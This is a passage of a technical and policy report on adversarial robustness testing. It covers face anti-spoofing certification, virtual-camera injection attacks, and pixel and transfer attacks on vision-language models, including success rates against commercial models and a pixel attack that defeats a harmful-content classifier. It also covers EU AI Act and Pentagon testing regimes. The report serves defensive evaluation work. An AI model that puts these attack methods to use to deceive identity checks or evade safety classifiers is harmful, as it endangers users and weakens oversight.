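| How far products differed | No public figures | From 0% to 59% of attacks missed, among the top ten for each type | Two of 18 met every standard |

At least two companies have results from both a commissioned test and a government one, and each did better in the commissioned test. Paravision says its software made no errors of either kind at iBeta's Level 2, compared with 1.7% and about 0.5% in the rally. Identy.io also reports no errors at Levels 1 and 2. In the rally, its system again stopped every attack but rejected 6% of genuine users.

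This is weak evidence that commissioned tests inflate scores. The rally included class C attacks and different people, and the companies may have entered different versions of their software. The gaps are also small, though that may be because companies usually reveal their alias only if they did well. Several of the 16 systems that missed at least one standard may have a laboratory certificate and a much larger gap. Homeland Security could find out by comparing its results with the public lists of certified products. Until it does, a buyer should ask every seller whether it entered the rally, and under which alias.

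### What fraudsters do, and what the tests leave out

ID.me, which verified identities for US state unemployment agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, according to Vassilev and colleagues. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures and videos of somebody else to claim benefits during the pandemic. The figure covers only the attempts that ID.me noticed, so it can't show how often such attacks succeed. But it suggests that testers are right to start with masks and photos, which all three testing arrangements cover.

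An attacker could also compute an adversarial pattern and print it on something like a pair of glasses. Neither the attacks NIST has named nor the examples of Homeland Security's three classes include this kind of attack. One of NIST's six undisclosed types might be of this kind, but outsiders can't tell. A low APCER is therefore no evidence that a product can withstand such patterns. These attacks are harder than they sound, because an impersonator has to pass as a live face and also be matched to the victim.

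In a third method, called an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a picture or video straight into the software, often through a virtual camera, a program that imitates a real one. There is no paper edge, screen glare or mask for the anti-spoofing software to detect. Injection would also let an attacker use the barely visible pixel changes that RobustBench tests, which a printer and camera would probably destroy.

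NIST left injection attacks out of its test, though Ngan and colleagues call them a particular concern on personal devices, where software can't easily distinguish a virtual camera from a real one. The published descriptions of Homeland Security's attack classes don't mention them either, and iBeta's levels are for presentation attacks, which by definition go through the camera. A buyer therefore needs a separate test, which could start with recording a genuine user and feeding the video into the seller's app through a virtual camera. If the app accepts the recording, a fraudster could use a similar video instead of a mask.

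## Vision-language models attacked through their images

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question or instruction, and answers in ordinary sentences instead of picking a label from a fixed list. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models can do this, as can open models such as LLaVA, whose parameters anyone can download. Someone who alters the picture can make the model describe things that aren't there, miss objects in it, or answer questions about it wrongly. Attackers also use images to try to make models break their safety rules, which is a different problem from misreading a picture.

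### From pixels to tokens

A language model represents each token of text, a word or part of a word, as a long list of numbers. A picture has to reach the model in the same form. LLaVA-1.5 divides a 336 × 336 pixel version of the picture into 576 squares of 14 × 14 pixels. A vision encoder, a network already trained to match pictures with descriptions, turns each square into a list of numbers, and a small connecting network converts these lists into image tokens. The language model processes the image tokens together with the question and predicts the answer one token at a time. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision instead has extra layers inside the language model that take in the encoder's output while the model processes the text.

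All these steps are arithmetic, so someone with the parameters can still compute how a slight change to each pixel would affect the answer. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; -\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\left(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x+\delta,\, p\right)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the correct answer, $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before it, and $\delta$ may not change any pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. The search is the same as for a classifier, except that the loss is summed over all the tokens of an answer. Text is harder to attack this way because an attacker can't change a word by a small fraction, as they can a pixel value.

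NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrates an image attack on a single picture. Given a photo of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?", Google's open model PaliGemma 2 answered "stop". NVIDIA then altered the pixels step by step to raise the score for "go" relative to "stop". After four steps, "stop" was still nearly four times as likely as "go", but after twenty, "go" was about 3,400 times as likely as "stop". The same method also produced the answer "eject", which the designers of a driving system might never have planned for. NVIDIA had full access to the model, and it used only one picture and one question, so the demonstration gives no success rate. NVIDIA also confined the changes to a white square to imitate a sticker, but says such patches are probably too brittle to work on a real object.

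*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that misleads several models using gradients computed through the vision encoder alone. This takes less memory and time than computing them through the language model as well. It also helps people who attack closed models, since they can develop their attacks on public encoders.

### Judging an answer in free text

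A tester of a classifier only has to compare two labels. Judging sentences is harder. Suppose a photo shows a parked bus, and the attacker wants the model to describe a black dog catching a frisbee on a beach. Four altered copies of the photo produce these descriptions:

- "A black dog catches a frisbee on a beach."
- "A dog runs across a field."
- "People throw a frisbee in a park."
- "A bus is parked by the road."

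A judge who requires the attacker's whole scene counts one success, or 25%. One who requires only the dog counts two, or 50%. One who accepts anything related to the scene counts three, or 75%.

Researchers usually have another language model judge whether an attack worked, because human judges are slow and expensive. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 photos and asked closed commercial models to describe them. GPT-4o then rated, from 0 to 1, how closely each description matched the tested model's description of the picture the attacker wanted it to describe instead. The table shows the attack success rate at four minimum scores for success.

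| Rating needed for success | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 72.3% | 75.4% | 94.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5 | 46.9% | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| 0.7 | 33.6% | 26.8% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
| 0.9 | 3.3% | 3.8% | 12.1% | 4.0% |

The descriptions are the same in every row, but GPT-5.4's figure falls from 75.4% to 3.8%. GPT-5.4 looks slightly less robust than GPT-5.2 at the most lenient pass mark but clearly more robust at 0.7. The usual pass mark is 0.5, which under the judge's instructions means roughly that both descriptions have the same main subject. That definition is sensible if the attacker wants to change what the model identifies as the main subject of the image.

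A judge can also count failed attacks as successes. Four older attacks succeeded on at most 2% of pairs against nearly every model that Yuan and colleagues tested them on, but on 9% to 16% against Google's open Gemma 3. At a pass mark of 0.3, they appeared to succeed on 54% to 68% of pairs against Gemma. This may be because Gemma describes unrelated pictures in similar terms. To check, testers should also have the judge rate descriptions of the unaltered photos and report how often those pass.

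Counting only the attacker's chosen answer understates how often the model is wrong. In one set of tests in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026), the paper's attack, MPCAttack, succeeded 29.54% of the time when the model had to give the attacker's chosen description and 63.99% when any wrong description counted. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) instead checks whether the answer still names the original object. This check catches an answer that omits a bus shown in the image, but would pass one that names the bus and adds a dog that isn't there, so a tester also needs to count invented objects.

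Whether an attack works also depends on the prompt. An altered photo that changes the answer to "What is this?" may have no effect on "Is it daytime?" *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) asked models whether a text matched a picture, and reported attack success rates from 34.57% on GPT-5 nano to 72.76% on GPT-4.1 nano. These figures can't be compared with the ones for descriptions, because the question was different and the attack altered the text as well as the picture. Malik and colleagues tried to defend models by warning them in the prompt that the picture might contain adversarial changes, but this barely helped an ordinary model against a strong attack.

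### A small drop from a low start

In December 2025, Fox and colleagues published a test of LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. They drew 500 random questions about photos from VQA v2, a standard dataset with human-written answers. With full access to both models, they altered the photos using 5 to 30 steps of projected gradient descent to cause any wrong answer. The attack budgets ranged from 2/255, which is almost invisible, to 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the whole picture. The table also shows each loss as a share of the model's starting accuracy.

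| Budget | LLaVA accuracy | Share lost | Llama accuracy | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | – | 42.8% | – |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 8% | 36.2% | 15% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 10% | 33.0% | 23% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 12% | 36.2% | 15% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 23% | 37.4% | 13% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 41% | 31.4% | 25% |

The last Llama figure comes from a separate run that started at 41.6%. Llama's largest fall, 10.4 percentage points, came at 4/255.

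Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama could be considered the more robust model because it lost fewer points, particularly under large changes. But a model that ignored the picture and always answered "yes" would get some questions right and lose no points under any attack. A model with a low starting score has fewer points to lose, and more wrong answers that an attack might turn into right ones by luck. When the changes to the image were small enough to go unnoticed, Llama lost a larger share of its accuracy than LLaVA.

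Llama's score before the attack is also suspect. Meta reports 75.2% on the full collection, and Fox and colleagues attribute most of the gap to their own set-up, such as how they formatted the prompt or prepared the images. If the set-up kept Llama from working properly, its results can't show how the attack would affect a working version.

The scoring was also lenient. An answer counted as correct if it contained any of the human answers or was part of one, so "no" would count if someone had written "snow".

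The results also show two of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list for gradient masking. Llama did better at 128/255 than at 2/255, and LLaVA still scored 51.4% when the attacker could replace the photo entirely. Some of LLaVA's correct answers may be guesses, though, since many of the questions need only a yes or no.

Stronger attacks on LLaVA have caused much larger losses. Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a smaller version, on 500 images from the same collection. Its accuracy fell from 75.46% to 26.34% after 100 steps of Auto-PGD at 8/255. It fell to zero after they ran a further series of attacks, which aimed at several acceptable answers instead of one and used more precise arithmetic on the images that survived. *PDA* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports that an undefended model scored 45% at 2/255 and 39% at 8/255. The models and scoring differ between these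 studies, but LLaVA's small losses in the December test were probably due to a weak attack rather than a robust model. That test is good evidence that both models are vulnerable, but it doesn't reliably show which is more vulnerable.

### Transfer attacks on commercial models

Outsiders usually test GPT, Claude and Gemini with transfer attacks built on public encoders. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) altered each photo until five public models represented it much like a chosen target picture. They used 1,000 pairs of pictures, a perturbation budget of 16/255, and GPT-4o as the judge, with a success threshold of 0.5. The table compares their attack with the two strongest earlier ones. They tested the table's last four models in August 2026.

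| Model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The researchers invented the most successful attack themselves and chose some of its settings by trying them on commercial models, which could inflate its results. But the attack still worked on most of the pictures against the models tested in August, which were not used to choose the settings. The figures for older attacks also have some independent support. Yuan and colleagues measured 37.9% for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-5.4, almost the same as the 38.3% in the table, though both groups used the same kind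 of pictures and the same judge.

Newer models are not consistently more robust. M-Attack, the 2025 forerunner of M-Attack-V2, had success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, according to its developers. The two 2026 studies measured only 22% to 23% for it on GPT-5.4. Part of that drop may come from differences in judging, and the new attack has since brought success rates most of the way back up. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 69.2% success on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on its successor, Claude 4.7.

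Step-by-step reasoning doesn't protect the models much either. When Yuan and colleagues switched it on, their attack's success rate rose from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4 and fell from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the encoder misreads the picture before the reasoning starts.

According to besthub.dev's *How a Near‑Invisible Image Can Make GPT‑5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 Spread False Claims*, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, a paper from an ETH Zurich team, used transfer attacks to make leading models say confidently that genuine historic photos, including one of the Apollo moon landing, were fabricated. Such errors can mislead people who use a chatbot to check facts.

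### Why closed models may be weaker than they look

A low success rate on a closed model may only mean that the attack was weak. When Yuan and colleagues built their attack on one public encoder instead of three, its success rate fell from 44.5% to 6% on GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 23% on Claude Opus 4.6. On GPT-5.6 Sol, the best earlier attack succeeded 32.3% of the time, about half as often as the new one.

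Direct attacks suggest how large the gap could be. At 4/255, Yuan and colleagues' transfer attack succeeded on only 4% of pictures on average across three closed models. At the same budget, Malik and colleagues, with full access to LLaVA, made it give a chosen caption nearly every time. LLaVA is an older, simpler model, so this doesn't prove that GPT or Claude would do as badly. An evaluator inside either company could find out by running the direct attack on its model.

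Image processing can hide weaknesses too. A slight blur cut the success rate of Yuan and colleagues' attack on GPT-5.4 to 3%, while JPEG compression left it at 48% in the same test. An adaptive attack, designed to account for the blur, might succeed much more often.

Other features of these tests make the models look worse than they might in use. A perturbation budget of 16/255 is twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10 and four times the usual limit for ImageNet. Yuan and colleagues' average attack success rate was 60% at 16/255 but 28.3% at 8/255. The attacker also has to control the image file, which is easy for someone posting a picture online but much harder for someone standing in front of a camera.

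### What the system cards cover

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its tests and risks. The summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 lists three kinds of test under "agentic safety": malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, influence operations, and prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. Anthropic also calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of such attacks. A model can ignore every hidden instruction and still mistake a bus for a dog, so none of these results can be compared with the 75.6% that Jia and colleagues measured on Claude Opus 5.

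OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes in its alignment section that finding no failures does not establish reliability across settings. This caution is about the model's conduct, but it applies equally to its vision. A buyer can't tell from the card how well the model handles altered images unless it reports the perturbation budget, the attack used, and accuracy before and after the attack.

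According to Fox and colleagues, Meta attacked Llama Guard 3 Vision, its own model for detecting harmful content, with pixel changes of up to 8/255. The share of harmful content the model misclassified rose from 21% to 70%. Meta published the result and recommended adversarial training before anyone deploys the model.

### Using both halves of NIST's taxonomy

NIST's taxonomy classes vision-language models as generative AI but covers evasion attacks under predictive AI. The generative AI part concentrates on attacks made through instructions that a user types or someone hides in material the model reads. A tester who used only that part could check for prompt injection and never run projected gradient descent. Testing based only on the predictive AI part could measure accuracy on short questions but miss a hidden instruction or an answer like "eject".

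Suppose an online shop wants a model to answer customers' questions about sellers' product photos. For the predictive half of the test, the tester could write 500 questions with short, definite answers, such as a product's colour, and measure robust accuracy. For the generative half, the tester could ask for full descriptions, count missed and invented objects, and put written instructions in some of the photos to see whether the model follows them.

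Vassilev and colleagues warn that taking in text as well as images doesn't automatically make a model more robust. Intact text might make up for a damaged picture, but an attack on the picture alone can still defeat the model. Adversarial training is too expensive for most practical uses of multimodal models.

Adversarial training can also make a model worse. When Malik and colleagues applied it to a LLaVA model with an ordinary encoder, the model's average accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and it still scored zero under their strongest attack. They did better with an encoder that had already been adversarially trained on a very large collection of images and text. By its developers' own measurements, that model scored 49.4% on unaltered pictures and 30.2% under the strongest attack at 8/255.

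## Who tests before deployment under EU law and in US defence purchasing

The sellers in the earlier cases could sell their products without an outside test of robustness. The EU's AI Act will require an assessment before some vision products can be sold, although the seller will often carry it out. In US defence purchasing, the buyer can test a system before paying for it.

### What Article 15 requires

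The AI Act applies its main testing duties to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, critical infrastructure or law enforcement. Others are safety components of products that already have their own EU safety laws. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 give the software that times a lift's doors as an example. The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market the provider.

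The EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Paragraph 4, on robustness, covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, such as those a dirty lens might cause, while deliberate attacks fall under paragraph 5, on cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly separates adversarial from non-adversarial causes of error. A provider could therefore report good "robustness" in the Act's sense after testing only against rain and blur.

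Paragraph 5 names five kinds of problem, most of which match classes in NIST's taxonomy.

| Term in Article 15 | Closest NIST classes | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Backdoor poisoning (.023), clean-label backdoor (.021) and other poisoning | Article 15 doesn't separate planted triggers from general damage |
| Model poisoning | Supply-chain model poisoning (.051) | Article 15 mentions only pre-trained components used in training |
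| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Evasion (.022), black-box evasion (.025) | Article 15 doesn't mention the attacker's knowledge |
| Confidentiality attacks | Model extraction (.031), membership inference (.033) | Article 15 doesn't separate copying a model from exposing its training data |
| Model flaws | None | NIST classifies attacks, not the weaknesses behind them |

The list omits energy-latency attacks, but paragraph 5 also requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's "performance", which should cover an image that slows a camera down. Providers must take measures against the listed attacks only "where appropriate". This lets them skip tests that make no sense for their product, such as membership inference on public images, but it also lets them argue that an inconvenient attack is irrelevant.

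Article 15 sets no minimum robust accuracy, perturbation budget or maximum attack success rate, and the 2026 amendments add none. It requires the Commission only to encourage others to develop benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. Providers must state their system's accuracy and the metric used in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that providers tested, but does not specify how to measure them.

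### Standards that are still drafts

The detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

The standard for paragraph 5 of Article 15 is prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which the two responsible European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, published as a draft in May 2026. The draft has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each attack in the article. Another part covers testing, including resistance to poisoning and adversarial attacks, assumptions about what the attacker knows, red-team exercises and the events in a system's life that call for a new test. The draft also has a short part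 on generative models, which Article 15 doesn't mention by name.

According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the draft should give "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. Its clause headed "Acceptance criteria" could contain a number, but the clause shares a page with four other headings, so it has no room for pass marks for every kind of product. The free preview shows only the heading, and DIN sells the full draft from €149.80. The draft is not yet a European standard, so no binding text currently sets a numerical robustness threshold.

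Public consultation on the draft ended on 15 July 2026 (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that their AI standards could skip the usual final vote if national members supported the draft at the consultation stage. The committee would then leave comments from the consultation for the next version. If it does this with prEN 18282, a weak attack that a tester pointed out in the draft could remain in the first published standard. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the writing of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

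The robustness standard is further behind, and its public listings contradict one another. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a draft of Part 2, "Accuracy and robustness", for January 2027, but the summary below that title describes a transparency standard. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* also lists Part 2 as transparency. DIN lists a new Part 4, begun in August 2026, that covers only accuracy. The committee seems to have reorganised the series, and it is unclear where robustness now belongs.

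ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, explains how to choose and apply formal methods to prove that a neural network is robust. It could help a provider calculate certified accuracy, but such proofs are infeasible for many large vision models. Following an ISO standard also does not by itself create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

### When a provider may assess itself

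Before selling a high-risk system, the provider needs a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out two procedures. In "internal control", the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation without outside involvement. In the other, a notified body, which is an assessment organisation approved by a national authority, does the checking.

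A notified body starts by reviewing documents rather than attacking the model. Annex VII of the Act lets it ask for further tests and requires it to run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can get the model's parameters only by giving reasons, and only after other ways of checking have proved insufficient. It may therefore have to test without the white-box access that Carlini and colleagues recommend for any robustness test.

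For most purposes in Annex III, the provider always assesses its own system. The exception is biometric systems, which a provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied the harmonised standards, or the "common specifications" that the Commission can issue in their place. If neither exists, or the provider has applied only part of a standard, it must use a notified body. Once the standards are finished, providers of biometric systems will be able to avoid the outside assessment they would need today. This makes sense if the standards require strong tests.

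None of this has much practical effect yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for purposes in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, mainly because standards and national authorities weren't ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III rules were due to start. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act, so no amendment from 2025 affects these dates. The delay covers only the parts of the Act that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, so Article 43 kept its start date of 2 August 2026, but assessors have nothing to check until those parts apply.

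The table applies the rules to five imagined products.

| Product | Category | Who assesses it | AI requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that looks for banned customers on a casino's cameras | Annex III, biometrics | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Camera that closes a road tunnel when it sees a stopped vehicle | Annex III, critical infrastructure | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
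| Scan-reading software that needs outside approval as a medical device | Regulated product | Usually a notified body, under medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Camera that stops a saw when a hand comes near | Machinery | Depends on machinery law | By 2 August 2028, through machinery law |
| Face check that only confirms a bank customer's identity | Not on the biometrics list | Nobody, under these rules | – |

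The supplier of the casino's remote face identification system can choose any notified body approved for that type of system. Since the amendment, each approval carries codes for the type of system, such as remote biometric identification, and can carry one for the technology, such as image and video. No code covers skill in adversarial testing, so the supplier should ask which attacks the body can run. A banned gambler wants to avoid recognition, so the tests should include hats, make-up and glasses with printed patterns. If the supplier sold the software for police use and needed an outside assessment, a public market surveillance authority would do it instead.

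**Non-biometric vision.** The tunnel camera's provider chooses which attacks to test. It could test pixel changes of up to 8/255, which a driver can't make, and never test a large printed picture on the back of a lorry. People could die if the camera misses a vehicle, yet the system doesn't need the outside assessment that the casino's software might need. The Commission can extend notified-body assessments to other Annex III systems, but it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

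Cars and machinery follow their own safety laws. Cars were already in this group, so Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to traffic-sign recognition. The amendment added machinery, and the Commission must now add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law. The bank's face check is exempt because Annex III covers remote identification but not checks that someone is who they claim to be. Most anti-spoofing products therefore need no assessment under the biometrics rules, even if a mask easily fools them.

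Two other provisions could let a high-risk system be deployed without an adversarial test. Under one of them, a system that meets the EU's general cybersecurity law for digital products also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, subject to certain conditions. How much this weakens the test depends on how thoroughly assessors under the general cybersecurity law look for adversarial examples.

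The second is a grace period, under which a provider that lawfully sells one unit before the relevant date can go on selling the same model without an assessment, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The casino's supplier could sell one copy in November 2027 and thousands in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but systems for casinos have no such deadline.

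### Testing by the buyer: HEART

The Pentagon has paid for tools that its own test engineers can use. HEART, the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, is free software that IBM built with the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a programme of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. According to DATAWorks' *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, HEART focuses on military uses such as drones and surveillance.

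HEART contains what its introduction calls an "essential subset" of the methods in a larger public library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). It works with image classifiers and object detectors, and it connects to other JATIC tools through MAITE, a set of shared formats for models, data and metrics. Engineers who write little code can use a graphical version.

HEART's attacks include some that suit a battlefield better than slight changes to every pixel. Safety's *heart-library*, a copy of the release notes, lists patch and laser attacks, a patch attack that needs no access to the model's internals, and an attack that makes the model represent one image much like another. HEART's glossary also describes GRAPHITE, which designs a patch that could be applied as stickers and adjusts it to work from different angles and in different light. It can work even when the attacker sees only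 the model's final label. All of these are evasion attacks, so testing with them can't reveal a backdoor.

A tester puts the model and images into the shared format, then measures performance before and after attacks of increasing strength. The HEART library's guidance recommends reporting how performance changes with the attacker's effort, such as the size of the change to the image or the number of queries, rather than giving a single score.

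Suppose an army wants a drone that recognises lorries. The drone's detector has a mean average precision of 0.60 on ordinary images, 0.55 when a patch covers 1% of a lorry's side and 0.30 when it covers 5%. On a side of 20 square metres, those patches measure 0.2 and 1 square metre. An enemy could easily carry the larger one, so the army might require in the contract a score above 0.45 with a patch that size, and this drone would fail. HEART provides the measurements, but the army still has to choose the attack and the pass mark.

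The code and instructions are public, but they don't show how any military system scored. The Pentagon has good reason to keep such results secret, since an enemy could learn from them which attacks to use. But outsiders then can't check whether the tests were any good, or compare a supplier's claims with what the army found.

### DARPA's test teams

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried separating testers from developers in its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme, which began in 2020. Some teams built defences, while others, including Two Six Technologies, MITRE, IBM, the University of Chicago and Google, built the tools to test them. These tools included Armory, a test platform, and APRICOT, a collection of about 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in real places. IBM's ART was also part of GARD.

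This arrangement kept the defence builders from controlling the evaluation tools and the evaluators from depending on the builders for fees. But the teams mostly worked on research models whose internals they could study. DARPA wrote in *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) that most demonstrations of attacks had taken place in laboratory conditions, with complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings.

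A newer programme tests whole vehicles. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* describes plans for a model "red team", a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The team is meant to test ground and air systems that forces could start using within one to three years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*.

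The test systems include an off-road vehicle with colour cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells applicants that the red team must consider effects on several sensors. A patch that hides a person from a colour camera may not work on a thermal one. DARPA also welcomes ordinary hacking skills, so the team could try to change the model file instead of fooling the camera.

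DARPA also plans to give the red team different amounts of information about the systems. If the team runs the same attacks at each level of access, the results could show how much a tester with poor access misses. The transfer attacks on cars and commercial chatbots leave this uncertain, so the figures would also be useful to civilian buyers.

DARPA gives no success rates on its programme pages. It says there that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risks to AI systems on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told DARPA that there is no well-developed capability for testing systems already in use. So the Pentagon is allowed to test what it buys, but it may not be able to test it well.

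### The case for self-assessment, and the replies

An outside assessment costs money and delays a sale, which hurts small companies most. Running the attacks is becoming a smaller part of that cost because AI agents can do some of the work cheaply. The expensive part is deciding which attacks matter and checking that the attacks that failed were strong enough to be a fair test. A provider that assesses itself properly has to pay for that too.

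A provider knows its product better than a notified body does. The notified body has only documents and whatever it can persuade the provider to show it, so it may run a weaker test. This is a good reason to give notified bodies more access rather than do without them, since a provider can also use its knowledge to avoid the attack most likely to succeed.

The shortage of testers seems the best argument for now against mandatory outside testing. In its consultations, the European Commission found delays in approving assessment bodies, and requiring an outside test when nobody can run it would keep safe products off the market. The amendment partly addresses this by letting bodies already approved under certain product laws assess the AI in those products, if authorities have checked that they meet some of the AI Act's requirements for notified bodies. These bodies must apply for approval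 under the Act by 28 January 2028. A body with decades of experience inspecting lifts may know nothing about gradient masking. But assessment companies have little reason to hire people who understand it until the law creates work for them.

Opponents of self-assessment point out that the provider gains from passing and chooses the test. Defenders reply that the provider must document its tests, and authorities can inspect the documents later and impose fines. The threat of fines works only if inspectors can tell from a technical file that the attack used in a test was weak. Nobody can compare the scores of self-assessed and externally assessed products yet, because the duties don't apply yet. The best substitute is the academic record, in which many developers overestimated their own defences without intending to deceive.

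Notified bodies have a conflict of interest too, because the provider normally chooses and pays them. The amendment removes the choice in one case, when a provider builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose AI model and the system needs an outside assessment. The Commission is then responsible for the assessment and passes the work to a notified body. There are exceptions, such as AI in regulated products. The provider still pays, but it can't look for a more lenient assessor.

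A military buyer has a better reason to want accurate test results, since its soldiers may die if the system fails. But the officials who run the purchase don't face that danger, and after spending five years and a large budget, they may not welcome a test that forces the supplier to start again. The test team should therefore report to somebody else.

### What happens after an update

Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Broadly, this is a change that the provider didn't plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The provider is the first to judge whether a change qualifies.

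That judgement is difficult without attacking the model again. Suppose the tunnel camera's provider retrains the model, and its accuracy rises from 94% to 95% on ordinary images but falls from 45% to 30% under attack. If the provider measures only the first figure, it will see an improvement and conclude that it needs no new assessment. It should rerun the adversarial tests on every version and use the results to decide.

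If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider can describe the changes in advance, and they then don't count as substantial modifications that require a new assessment. But the provider can't predict what data attackers will feed the model, and attackers have repeatedly poisoned systems that learn from their users. Such systems therefore need regular tests for backdoors, even if every change followed the plan.

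A product can also become less secure without changing. If someone publishes a better attack in 2029, a model assessed in 2028 may become easy to fool. Article 43 doesn't require a new assessment, because nobody has modified the model. The provider still has to keep cybersecurity at an appropriate level throughout the system's life and monitor the product after sale. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and could use it to tell providers to test old models against important new attacks.

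The grace period may discourage suppliers from retraining exempt older models against new attacks, because a significant design change would make the whole Act apply to that product. Authorities could reduce this risk by making clear that a security fix alone doesn't count as a significant change.

A defence buyer has no such legal trigger and can retest whenever it likes, if the contract entitles it to every new version. With the model and images already in HEART's shared format, repeating last year's attacks should take little work, and the buyer can add any attacks published since. A field exercise with a real vehicle is much harder to repeat. It makes sense to run the software tests on every update and send the vehicle back to the red team when the scores fall, or when the supplier changes a sensor or the rules for how the vehicle acts on the model's output.
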